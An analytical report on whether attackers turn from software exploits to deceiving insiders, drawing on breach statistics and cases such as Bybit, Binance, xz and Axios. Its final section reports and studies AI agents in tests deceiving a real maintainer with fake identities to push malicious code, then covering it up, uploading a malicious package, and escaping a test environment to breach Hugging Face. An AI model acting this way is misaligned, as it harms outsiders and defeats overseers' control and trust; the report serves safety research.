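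| Using stolen or weak credentials | 22% | 13% |
| Phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Pretexting | Not listed separately | 6% |

Pretexting means inventing a situation to win someone's trust, often by phone. The first row rose by more than half, and software flaws became the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. That row should have fallen if software had become harder to break into and attackers had moved to people, so the test for displacement goes no further for organisations as a whole.

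The likely reason is that defenders fell behind. Verizon found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43, as the typical organisation had 50% more of them to fix. AI probably contributed little to this, since the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

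Phishing stayed at 16%, and the share of breaches involving what Verizon calls the human element rose only from 60% to 62%. That share is a poor measure of deception because it also includes ordinary mistakes by staff.

The fall in credential abuse is the easiest figure to misread. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026) attributes part of the fall to pretexting being counted separately, so some breaches were relabelled even though the attackers' methods hadn't changed. The total number of breaches had also almost doubled since the previous edition, so 13% of the new total, about 2,600 breaches, is no fewer than 22% of the old one. Attackers also use credentials after the first step of a breach. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, they abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches.

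Comparing industries gives a rough check of the prediction that hardened organisations should see relatively more attacks on people. In Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), 38% of manufacturers' breaches came through software flaws and 13% through phishing. Financial companies generally spend more on security, and their figures of 22% and 20% fit the prediction. But healthcare, which is not generally considered hardened, had 20% and 14%, a balance closer to finance than to manufacturing. Verizon also cautions that reporting rules differ between industries.

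In its 2025 investigations, Mandiant found that 32% of intrusions with an identified first step began with a software flaw, the most common starting point for the sixth year running. Voice phishing, in which an attacker deceives someone by phone, came second at 11%. Stolen credentials fell from 16% to 9%.

That second place is the best evidence in the annual reports for the claim. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) presents the year's figures as a sign that attackers are changing their approach to get past modern security controls. Phone calls do escape email filters, but email phishing fell from 22% of intrusions in 2022 to 17% in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. Email and voice phishing together made up 17% in 2025, less than email alone in 2022. Much of the change may therefore be attackers switching from one way of deceiving people to another. Mandiant also redefined its phishing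 categories for this edition to separate live conversations from emails, which makes the comparison with earlier years less exact.

The balance is different in the cloud. SecurityWeek reports that voice phishing was the most common method of attack in Mandiant's cloud investigations, at 23%, compared with 15% for email phishing and 6% for software flaws. Cloud providers patch their own systems, so customers have fewer servers to patch themselves, and attackers have more reason to target people with logins. Displacement would produce this kind of difference between types of system, but these figures don't prove it. There is no earlier figure for the same systems, and two criminal groups that specialise in phone calls accounted for much of the total.

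### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the third annual count, covers internet crime reported by people and businesses. They filed just over a million complaints in 2025 and reported losing $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before. Fraud accounted for 85% of the losses. Some of this fraud closely resembles attacks on credential holders. In about 4,700 complaints, with losses of $360 million, criminals had taken over accounts by posing as a bank's support staff or by similar means.

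Other figures in the same data suggest the opposite. O'Neill and Heiding used the rise in phishing complaints to 300,000 in 2023 as a sign that deception was growing. Complaints have since fallen by more than a third, to 193,000 in 2024 and 191,561 in 2025 (CU Times, *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025*, 2026). Business email compromise, in which criminals deceive staff into paying them, is the category most similar to deceiving an approver. It cost $2.9 billion in 2023, $2.8 billion in 2024 and $3.0 billion in 2025. The latest increase was about 10%, well below the rise in overall losses.

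These sums are not comparable with the recorded cost of technical attacks. The FBI recorded $32 million in ransomware losses, about a hundredth of the figure for business email compromise, but that total normally leaves out lost business, staff time and replacement equipment. It also excludes attacks that companies reported directly to an FBI field office, and some victims report no loss at all.

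### Who reports and who investigates

These sources disagree partly because they cover different victims. Someone who has sent their savings to a fraudster knows it and may complain to the FBI, while someone whose details leaked from a company's unpatched server may never find out. Companies usually call in Mandiant after a serious intrusion, so Mandiant's cases include few fake invoices for a few thousand dollars.

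Incident response firms can reach different answers even when they do the same kind of work. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) found that phishing was the most common starting point for attacks, in more than a third of its cases, after two quarters in which another method had led. Talos' clients differ from Mandiant's, and public bodies and healthcare providers made up nearly half of its work that quarter. A single quarter also contains few cases. Someone could therefore support the claim that attackers had moved to people, or the claim that they had not, by choosing which firm's data to cite.

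Technical attacks also leave better evidence than attacks on people. A server may keep a log of the request that compromised it, but a phone call to the help desk leaves little behind unless somebody recorded it. Mandiant classifies a case as stolen credentials when the first sign of trouble is an intruder logging in with a valid account. Some of those intruders will have bought the password from a criminal whose malware collected it. Others will have talked an employee out of it weeks earlier, but the figures don't count those cases as attacks on people.

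Counting victims also gives a biased picture of which methods attackers choose. A gang that finds one flaw in a widely used business program can rob dozens of companies in a week, and each counts as a separate breach, while a gang that spends the same week persuading one administrator adds only one. The rise in software exploits could therefore come from a few groups whose flaws each worked against many companies, even as a larger number of groups switched to targeting people. The annual reports don't track the same attackers from year to year, so they can't show whether this happened.

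AI's role is even harder to measure. The FBI first counted complaints involving AI in 2025, recording 22,364 with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total. Victims can report AI only when they notice it, and a well-written email doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report* that there is still only limited systematic data on how common and severe such crimes are.

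Criminals also used AI for more than deception. Verizon found that the median attacker in its data had sought AI's help with 15 known techniques, from choosing targets to writing malware. Fewer than 2.5% of its observations of AI-assisted malware involved rare techniques. Jackson and colleagues describe a spying campaign from late 2025 in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, including finding flaws and moving through networks. Mandiant nevertheless declined to call 2025 the year breaches became the direct result of AI. The annual reports thus cover a period before AI alone could have much effect on either route.

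### The warnings of late 2026

On 24 November 2026, more recently than any of these counts, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. The attacks involved familiar weaknesses and cheap tools, though some attackers also used illicitly resold access to AI models. According to CyberScoop, the agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

This is evidence against displacement so far, though the cost comparison predicts the same pattern for organisations that have not strengthened their technical security. It does not rule out a shift at the minority that have, because a national agency mostly sees attacks that succeed or cause alarm, and those are concentrated among badly defended organisations.

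On 5 December the FBI also issued a warning. Newsweek reported that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Such a warning can prepare operators for more attacks, but it can't show that attackers shifted from systems to people without a count of technical attacks and attacks on people from before the campaigns began.

Verizon's next edition should provide a better test. If it follows the usual calendar, it will cover November 2025 to October 2026, including the first months of record patching and the start of the autumn's attacks. If software exploits fell and pretexting rose at organisations that patched quickly, without a similar rise in pretexting at slower ones, that would be the first good sign of displacement in the annual record.

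## Trace how attackers reach insiders

Unlike most annual breach reports, investigations of single attacks sometimes show whether the attacker tried to break into the software before targeting staff, or what an employee thought was happening. The cases below can help show whether attackers turned to people because a technical route had failed, and whether they needed AI. The attackers reached a person in every case, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are.

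### Staff logins and help desks

Since early 2026, a criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6671 has been phoning office workers and pretending to be their company's IT department. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The group hires callers, who often ring employees' personal phones, which company security tools don't cover. The caller says the employee must switch to passkeys or update their extra login check, and sends them to a copy of the company's login page. When the employee enters their password there, the criminals immediately use it on the real page. The employee also supplies any code or approval the real page requires, believing it is part of the set-up. The criminals then register their own device so they can get back in.

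The extra login check worked as designed, since the right employee received the request and confirmed it. Larsen and colleagues found no security flaw in the login products and recommend passkeys or hardware keys, which would not have worked on the fake page. The criminals were using the move to safer logins as an excuse to call people who had not yet switched. A company may therefore be especially exposed while introducing passkeys, because staff who have heard about the change have more reason to believe the caller.

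One login can open many of a company's cloud services. In one case, the group used a script to download more than a million files from a single victim. After stealing data, the group threatens to publish it. It typically demands millions of dollars at first and often settles for low six figures if the victim negotiates. It has also left threatening voicemails for executives and, in severe cases, made false emergency calls to send police to employees.

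By May, the group had targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and Britain. It said it was retiring the name BlackFile, but *Google links UNC6671 to cloud extortion brand shift* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in August that the same people or close associates were using four other names. *The call that comes from your own IT desk* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Google traced about $10.7 million in bitcoin payments to the group between January and May. Its targets changed from manufacturers, healthcare providers and insurers in the spring to private equity firms, law firms and credit rating agencies by July. Two of the best-known targets were Blackstone and CME, according to *Hackers Target Blackstone, CME and Other Wall Street Firms in Phone-Based Scam* (Abdullahi, 2026).

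Larsen and colleagues attribute none of this to AI. They describe hired callers and ordinary scripts, and they noticed mistakes in some follow-up emails that suggested a human had written them. The group was already earning millions with hired callers, but an AI system that could talk to targets itself, like the one in the telephone trial, might let it make many more calls.

These callers pretend to be the help desk, but other criminals deceive real support staff. Security Buzz's *UNC6783 Is Turning Enterprise Support Channels into Extortion Entry Points* describes a group that uses live chat to approach help desks and the outside companies that run them. A third group has posed as IT support to get into dozens of American law and financial firms, as Reams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeking Counsel*. AI would not have been much help with another tactic, reported in TechNadu's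 *UNC3753 Targeted US Law Firms in Vishing Extortion Campaign*, in which people who may be connected to that group tried to enter offices dressed as IT technicians and copy files onto USB drives.

### Transaction signers

The attackers who stole $1.46 billion from Bybit needed its signers to approve the transfer by mistake, and they got there by first compromising another company. Bybit managed its main reserve through Safe{Wallet}, a service for wallets that need several signatures. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the attackers used social engineering on a Safe{Wallet} developer in early February 2025 and took over the developer's computer.

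The developer had to pass an extra login check every 12 hours to work on Safe{Wallet}'s systems on Amazon's cloud. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* reports that the attackers tried several times to set up their own access and failed. They then hijacked sessions the developer had already logged in to, so they had to work the same hours as the developer. On 17 February they inserted malicious code into the web page that customers used to review transactions, and four days later Bybit's staff used that page for a routine transfer.

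The signers thought they were moving money from a cold wallet, which is kept offline, to one that Bybit used more often. NCC Group's *in depth technical analysis of the bybit hack* explains that they were giving the attackers control of the cold wallet. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. CertiK's *bybit incident technical analysis* cites his account that the page had disguised the transaction from every signer.

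Requiring several signatures protects against one dishonest or careless signer, but it gave little protection here because all the signers relied on the same false page. Each signer's hardware device could have provided a separate check, but such devices often showed a complicated transaction as a string of characters that few people could interpret. The signatures were genuine, and investigators cited by DL News found no flaw in Safe{Wallet}'s contracts or source code and no break-in at Bybit itself.

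None of these accounts describes the attackers using AI in the theft. They had to deceive a developer, write code targeting one customer's wallet and wait for a routine transfer.

### Engineers with access to wallets

At Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, the thieves didn't need anyone to approve a payment. They took about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026 by reaching the few engineers whose computers gave access to the system that signs withdrawals. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, sets out the company's account:

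1. *June.* An engineer on the wallet team clicked on a search advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer and several colleagues did.
2. *September.* Someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a genuine recruitment site. After interviews, the engineer downloaded a supposed coding assignment onto a work computer. It contained malware that the computer's security software didn't detect.
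3. *20 October.* The attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of the first engineer and a third. On the first engineer's machine they found a token, a stored digital pass, that let its holder install programs on the company's servers.
4. *29 October.* Working from the third engineer's computer, they used the stolen credentials to install a program that asked the signing service for withdrawals.

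Five wallets sent out 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, partly because Binance had to devise new procedures to cancel the permissions the attackers had obtained.

The second engineer believed the job was real. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the interviews included a video call with the supposed chief executive of a company that did not exist. The theft took a human route because it depended on an employee's mistaken decision to run a coding test, although nobody agreed to the withdrawals themselves.

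Two controls worked as designed. In June, Binance's security team found the infection and replaced everything the attackers could have used to log in again, but the attackers still knew who worked on the wallets. In October, the private keys apparently stayed secret. In its *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, Binance said it had found no evidence that they leaked. But the signing service used the keys for the attackers because the request came from a program that seemed to have permission.

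By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen money had been frozen or intercepted, which left the thieves with about $3.45 billion. Binance had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If all of those had been attempts comparable to the successful one, an attacker could have spent $59 million on each of the 58 and still broken even. They were probably not comparable, but a high rate of blocked attacks is little comfort when one success can bring in this much. IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026) reports that customers withdrew a net $4.72 billion after the theft, although Binance promised to cover their losses.

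### The AI tool at Binance

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new thing about the theft was the victim's AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps as a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he says. He thinks companies have spent years asking what criminals can do with AI, and too little time asking what criminals can do with the AI that companies give their own staff.

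Segal is right that each of those steps has worked without AI before. The attackers could still have used a model to write the malware or prepare the interviews, and neither would necessarily leave a trace. So far, though, their use of AI is only presumed. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded to the theft by saying that AI was "just making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presents this as an explanation of the theft, but his remark is about hacking in general. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to make such thefts worse soon.

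The internal tool's role is better established because Binance itself reported it. How much the AI mattered depends on what the tool could do. If it only had permission to run commands on colleagues' computers, an ordinary remote-management program with the same permission would have been just as useful to the attackers. If it took requests in plain language and decided which to carry out, it did the job of a person with authority, and an attacker could try to mislead it as they would that person. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, so permissions were probably at least part of the problem.

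### Bribed and planted insiders

Some attackers pay insiders rather than deceive them. In May 2025 the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid a small group of overseas support agents to copy customers' details. The agents needed access to names, addresses, account balances and images of identity documents to help customers, but they couldn't see passwords or move money. The criminals wanted the details so they could call customers, pose as Coinbase and talk them into handing over their cryptocurrency.

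The limits on the agents' access therefore worked, but the criminals got around them by using data from bribed agents to deceive customers. Coinbase had dismissed some agents it noticed looking up records without a business reason, but nearly 70,000 customers' data had already been taken. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest, and estimated that repaying customers and repairing the damage would cost between $180 million and $400 million. In its disclosure, Coinbase described cash payments and did not mention AI.

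North Korea has gone further by getting its own people hired. Its remote IT workers apply for jobs under stolen or invented identities, and helpers in the United States keep the company laptops running at American addresses, so the employer believes it has hired a local programmer. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, who kept such laptops at her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. According to the US Justice Department, her scheme placed workers at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. Most of these workers seem to want the salary, but some have also stolen data or cryptocurrency.

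In July 2024, the security-training company KnowBe4 described how it had hired an impostor. The applicant passed four video interviews, and the photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. The background check came back clean because the identity belonged to a real American, but the check did not establish that the applicant was that person. KnowBe4 noticed malware on the new employee's laptop soon after it arrived and cut off access before losing any data.

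AI's contribution is clearest in this scheme. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using Claude to invent careers, pass coding tests and then do the work. Some seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without it. The scheme had existed for years before that, so it didn't depend on AI, but the need for years of training had limited how many people North Korea could send. If a model can do the job, the regime can use people without that training.

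### Software maintainers

A maintainer decides what goes into a program and publishes new versions of it. Millions of computers may install a new version without anyone checking it again, so deceiving one volunteer maintainer can be worth more to an attacker than deceiving a company's entire IT department.

The best-known precedent is the attack on xz, a set of compression tools used throughout Linux. One person, Lasse Collin, maintained it in his spare time. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent useful improvements. In 2022 other accounts, apparently fake, complained that updates were too slow and pressed Collin to share control. He had written openly about his mental health and the limits of an unpaid hobby. Collin believed he had found a reliable helper, and over time he gave Jia Tan permission to publish releases.

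In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions of the compression software XZ Utils that contained a back door, a hidden way into computers that used SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer. Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer, so a check of where the releases came from would have raised no alarm. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the back door after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few computers in ordinary use.

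Nothing in the public record suggests that Jia Tan needed AI. The attack took more than two years of competent programming and patience. A coding model could now do much of the programming, and one person could perhaps try to win the trust of many projects' maintainers at once. AI could also easily run the fake accounts. In a British test in July 2026, an AI agent created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer.

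In 2026, attackers stole a maintainer's authority much more quickly. On 31 March, they published two malicious versions of Axios, a package with around 100 million weekly downloads that programmers use to fetch data over the web. The lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, later explained that someone had impersonated the founder of a real company and invited him to a convincing online workspace. During a video meeting, he saw a message saying that something on his computer was out of date. He installed what he took to be the missing component, and it gave the attackers control of his machine.

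The attackers could then publish as him. The package registry accepted the new versions because they came with valid credentials. An extra login check does little once an intruder controls a computer where the owner is already logged in. The registry removed the versions after about three hours. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group that it had earlier seen using AI in other operations. Saayman described a copy of the founder's likeness, which could have been AI-generated video or just borrowed pictures, so it is plausible but unproven that the attackers used AI here.

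### What the attackers tried first

No attacker in these cases is known to have failed to break the software and then approached the staff, and no group known for exploiting flaws is known to have taken up deception. If displacement were happening, patterns like these should appear.

At Bybit, the attackers failed to set up their own access to Amazon's cloud. But they had already deceived the developer by then, and they responded to the failure with another technical step. At Binance, the June clean-up blocked the attackers, and they moved from one engineer to another, using deception on both.

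The attackers' history is also evidence against a recent switch to targeting insiders. The FBI blames the same North Korean group, TraderTraitor, for both thefts, although North Korea denies it. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports the accusation for the second. North Korean hackers had already used a fake job offer against the Ronin bridge in 2022, long before AI began finding software flaws by the hundred, so fear of better-patched software can't be why they adopted the method. Breaking a private key by calculation has never been practical, and people with access to keys were an obvious target from the start.

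UNC6671 is a better fit because its phone calls are part of the shift that followed the adoption of extra login codes. But Larsen and colleagues describe a group that has relied on calls since it appeared. Its members may have used other methods before, or they may be newcomers who copied what was working.

The xz attack can also be read as displacement. Experts examine the main SSH program closely, but Jia Tan went through a library that got little scrutiny and that some systems loaded alongside it. The people behind the name may have looked for a flaw in SSH and given up, or they may have preferred a back door that only they could use, which an ordinary flaw would not have given them.

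A lack of traces doesn't prove that attackers never tried or considered a technical attack. Companies rarely announce the technical attacks they block, and an attacker may reject the technical route after an hour's research without touching the target. Binance said it had stopped 57 threats but didn't break them down by method. If most were attempts on its software, the October theft would look more like displacement than it does now.

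### Where AI made a difference

| Case | Insider | AI's part | Scale of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6671 | Deceived employees | None reported | About $10.7 million in traced payments |
| Bybit | Deceived developer and signers | None reported | $1.46 billion stolen |
| Binance | Deceived engineers | Victim's own tool shown; attackers' AI presumed | About $6.3 billion stolen |
| Coinbase | Bribed support agents | None reported | $180–400 million, by its own estimate |
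| North Korean workers | Planted employees | Shown in applications and daily work | More than $17 million from one scheme |
| xz | Planted maintainer | None reported | Few ordinary computers affected |
| Axios | Deceived maintainer | Possible | Malicious versions available for about three hours |

The thefts that most clearly used AI were not the largest. All seven methods could have worked without the attackers using AI, though the North Korean employment scheme would probably have been smaller. AI may have saved the other attackers some time and money, but investigators would often be unable to tell whether it had. Detecting synthetic voices or faces would not have stopped the hired callers, the bribes or Bybit's false web page.

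Technical weaknesses mattered more often. The attackers needed control of somebody's computer at Safe{Wallet}, at Binance and in the Axios case, and at Drift too if Nexus Mutual's account is right. The technical and human routes complemented each other in these cases, since each attack started with a lie but better protection for that computer could have stopped it.

### Deceived and willing insiders

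Bybit's signers would have refused if they had seen the real transaction, but Coinbase's bribed agents knew what they were doing. Clearer screens, call-backs and passkeys can help people who want to do the right thing, but have little effect on someone selling access. An employer has to guard against willing insiders by limiting what each person can access alone and watching for unusual use of that access.

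Planted insiders usually get in by deceiving someone honest. Jia Tan deceived Collin, and KnowBe4's new employee deceived its recruiters. Better identity checks help recruiters catch the deception, but once the wrong person has the job, only limits on access help.

A deceived employee can also have a reason to hide what happened. Segal points out that people who suspect a job interview was fake can't report it without admitting that they were looking for another job, possibly on a company laptop. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance, where more than a month could have passed between the interview and the first use of the AI tool. He suggests that employers promise in advance not to punish people for reporting such a mistake, since otherwise employers will hear about it late or not at all.

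## See what an AI system does when its task looks blocked

Criminals rarely explain why they approached an employee instead of attacking a server, but when the attacker is an AI model under test, researchers can read a record of everything it tried and much of its reasoning. They can also replay a decision under different circumstances. In July 2026, a model that AISI was testing got stuck on a hacking exercise and tried to deceive a software maintainer who had no connection to the exercise. This is the nearest thing to a test of displacement for an AI system, though nobody planned it as one.

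### The July incident

AISI was comparing two simulated networks by asking AI models to find a protected piece of data inside them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it carried out 122 runs with seven models. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because it wanted to see the most the models could do. In 10 runs, a model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 of these actions:

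| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of nine runs, about one in five for Mythos 5, comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Most of the actions were part of one effort between 25 and 28 July, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that it posted endorsements from accounts it controlled and emailed developers under invented names. When a member of the public identified the malware, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and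 claimed that the malicious part had got in by accident. It then arranged more endorsements and timed them to look independent.

The maintainer refused the code. AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. It stopped every run within an hour and has found no evidence of real-world harm. It also reported that several attempts had nearly succeeded, and that they failed because people were alert, since technical safeguards would not reliably have stopped them.

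The maintainer was a credential holder, since the project accepts code that a maintainer approves. The xz attackers had used a similar method but spent more than two years earning trust, while Mythos 5 made its attempt within four days. The short timeline probably made the deception easier to spot, so the refusal is little reassurance about an agent with more time.

The model used deception to pursue the goal AISI gave it, though nobody had told it to and AISI did not intend it. This is misalignment, but a narrower case than a model pursuing goals of its own.

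### Blocked or just difficult

In some runs, a mistake in AISI's prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. This fits displacement well, because the agent went looking for a person when the technical route looked closed. AISI sees good reason to believe that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more "transgressive" solutions.

But the agent also acted this way in runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise as intended, so the behaviour did not require a truly blocked task. AISI therefore could not have prevented it just by correcting the prompt. These runs don't rule out displacement, because a task can look blocked after hours of failure even if a solution exists.

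Comparing how often the agent targeted people with and without the faulty prompt would be more informative, but ten runs are too few for a reliable comparison. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it left behind, so a single decision to target outsiders could have influenced several runs.

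AISI gives three other reasons for caution. Ordinary users don't get these models with the filters off. The prompt did not forbid social engineering, because AISI had assumed that well-trained models wouldn't need to be told. And Mythos 5 often called the maintainers "personas", which suggests it may have thought they were simulated. If so, deceiving them might have been a legitimate way to solve the puzzle, and would reveal little about how it treats real people.

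### Telling the model that its target is real

AISI and Anthropic each published a follow-up on 23 October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When the record of a long task grows too large for a model to handle at once, the model condenses it into notes and works from those. The researchers took the notes from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

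In one version of the experiment, the model continued its task for up to 50 steps. Another AI system simulated the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet. In the other version, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and what the exercise allowed.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued to prepare or carry out the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

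Information about the victim made no measurable difference, but a direct order stopped most of the attacks. A company that deploys an AI agent therefore shouldn't expect it to work out from context whom it may approach, even if it can give the right answer when asked.

Other models showed the same gap. Six of the seven in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said this would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one that never did. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap.

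The models may have recognised the harm and gone ahead anyway, or many of them may never have considered it until somebody asked, which would be less sinister but no safer for the maintainer. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the replays that ended in an attack.

### Reasons that suit the task

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected models' arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and identified 15 that were clearly invalid. The most common was that the maintainer had to be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files too.

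Two of the other arguments bear directly on displacement. Mythos 5 argued in about a third of its answers that the exercise must have a solution, and in about a quarter that the other ways in looked blocked. It concluded that the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This reasoning is circular because it assumes that deceiving the maintainer was the intended solution. Mythos 5 also used a blocked technical route to justify attacking a person.

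These answers may not reveal what caused the attack. A model can produce a justification afterwards, as people do, and a different question might produce a different justification. But every invalid argument supported continuing the task, and Mythos 5 made more of them as its attack went on. Less capable models made fewer such mistakes, so Järviniemi and colleagues think the mistakes came from biased reasoning rather than lack of ability.

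*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also considered its own model's behaviour severe, for dishonesty as well as overreach.

### Whether newer models are better

To find out how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each began with notes describing many failed attempts, and each named a permitted target. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and analysed why it stopped when it didn't:

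| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
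| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two models with a rate of zero, Opus 5.5 mostly declined, while GPT-5.5 mostly thought it would fail. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might therefore have gone ahead. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since three quarters of its runs reached a length limit before they were due to end.

The practical obstacles included trouble opening email and GitHub accounts. An agent can't impersonate a contributor without an account, so a website's checks on new accounts also protect the maintainers who use it. Better checks would then reduce attacks on maintainers (diffusion of benefits) rather than shift attacks onto them (displacement).

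Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but their reasoning also mentioned more often that researchers might be testing their conduct. Mythos 5's reasoning did so in only 2% of runs. A newer model may have behaved well because it recognised the test, and may behave differently with a real maintainer during ordinary work. AISI therefore couldn't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as the point on which AISI and Anthropic disagree, and gives improved training as the rival explanation.

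A model may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is judging its ethics, but worse if it thinks its victims are imaginary. In its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra described the responses from its tools as fabricated in 89% of runs. If it acted more freely because nothing seemed real, its 32% may overstate what it would do on the internet. Researchers need to know what a model suspects as well as how often.

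A low rate in one test doesn't guarantee a low rate in another, so someone choosing a model shouldn't treat one test's result as a fixed property of it. In a September assessment of earlier incidents, Anthropic used a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, compared with 1% or less in AISI's exercises. The two tests used different scenarios and counted different actions, so the lack of a permitted solution may not explain the gap.

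### Two incidents that stayed technical

In two other incidents, both revealed in July, agents relied mainly on technical methods. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. Anthropic had asked the model to break into a fictional company and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

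A document in the exercise mentioned that one of the fictional company's users regularly installed a package that did not yet exist on PyPI. Mythos 5 decided to publish a package under that name. It spent most of the session trying to get an email account that PyPI would accept, and while doing so looked for a phone number and money to pay for one. Once it published the package, 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages automatically. One system leaked a login, which the model used to enter that company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

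The plan depended on a fictional user installing the wrong package, so it wasn't purely technical, but the model did not persuade anyone. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes the methods in this and two other Claude incidents as basic hacking, such as exploiting weak passwords.

The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment. OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) carries Hugging Face's account, in which an autonomous agent system ran the whole intrusion and reached some internal datasets and several service credentials.

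OpenAI might have stopped the agents sooner. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that the company missed warning signs despite evidence of suspicious behaviour. The failure was partly due to poor supervision, but the agents did not need to deceive their supervisors to get out. The Record reports AISI's view that neither the OpenAI nor the Anthropic incidents involved deceiving people, and that deception made AISI's own case new.

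### Why deceive a person in one case and not another

Mythos 5 was responsible for both the PyPI upload and AISI's most serious case, so it can't have a fixed preference for one route. One difference between the cases is that PyPI publishes a package automatically once someone has a working account, while an open-source project normally needs a maintainer to accept a stranger's code. An agent trying to change the project therefore has to deal with the maintainer.

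On this explanation, the approval rule led the agent to a person, and would have done so however strong the surrounding software was. The explanation accounts for how Mythos 5 behaved once it had picked the project, but not for why it picked it. Nothing in AISI's exercise pointed to that maintainer. The model found the maintainer's account when it was short of other leads and searched GitHub for projects that loosely matched the exercise's theme.

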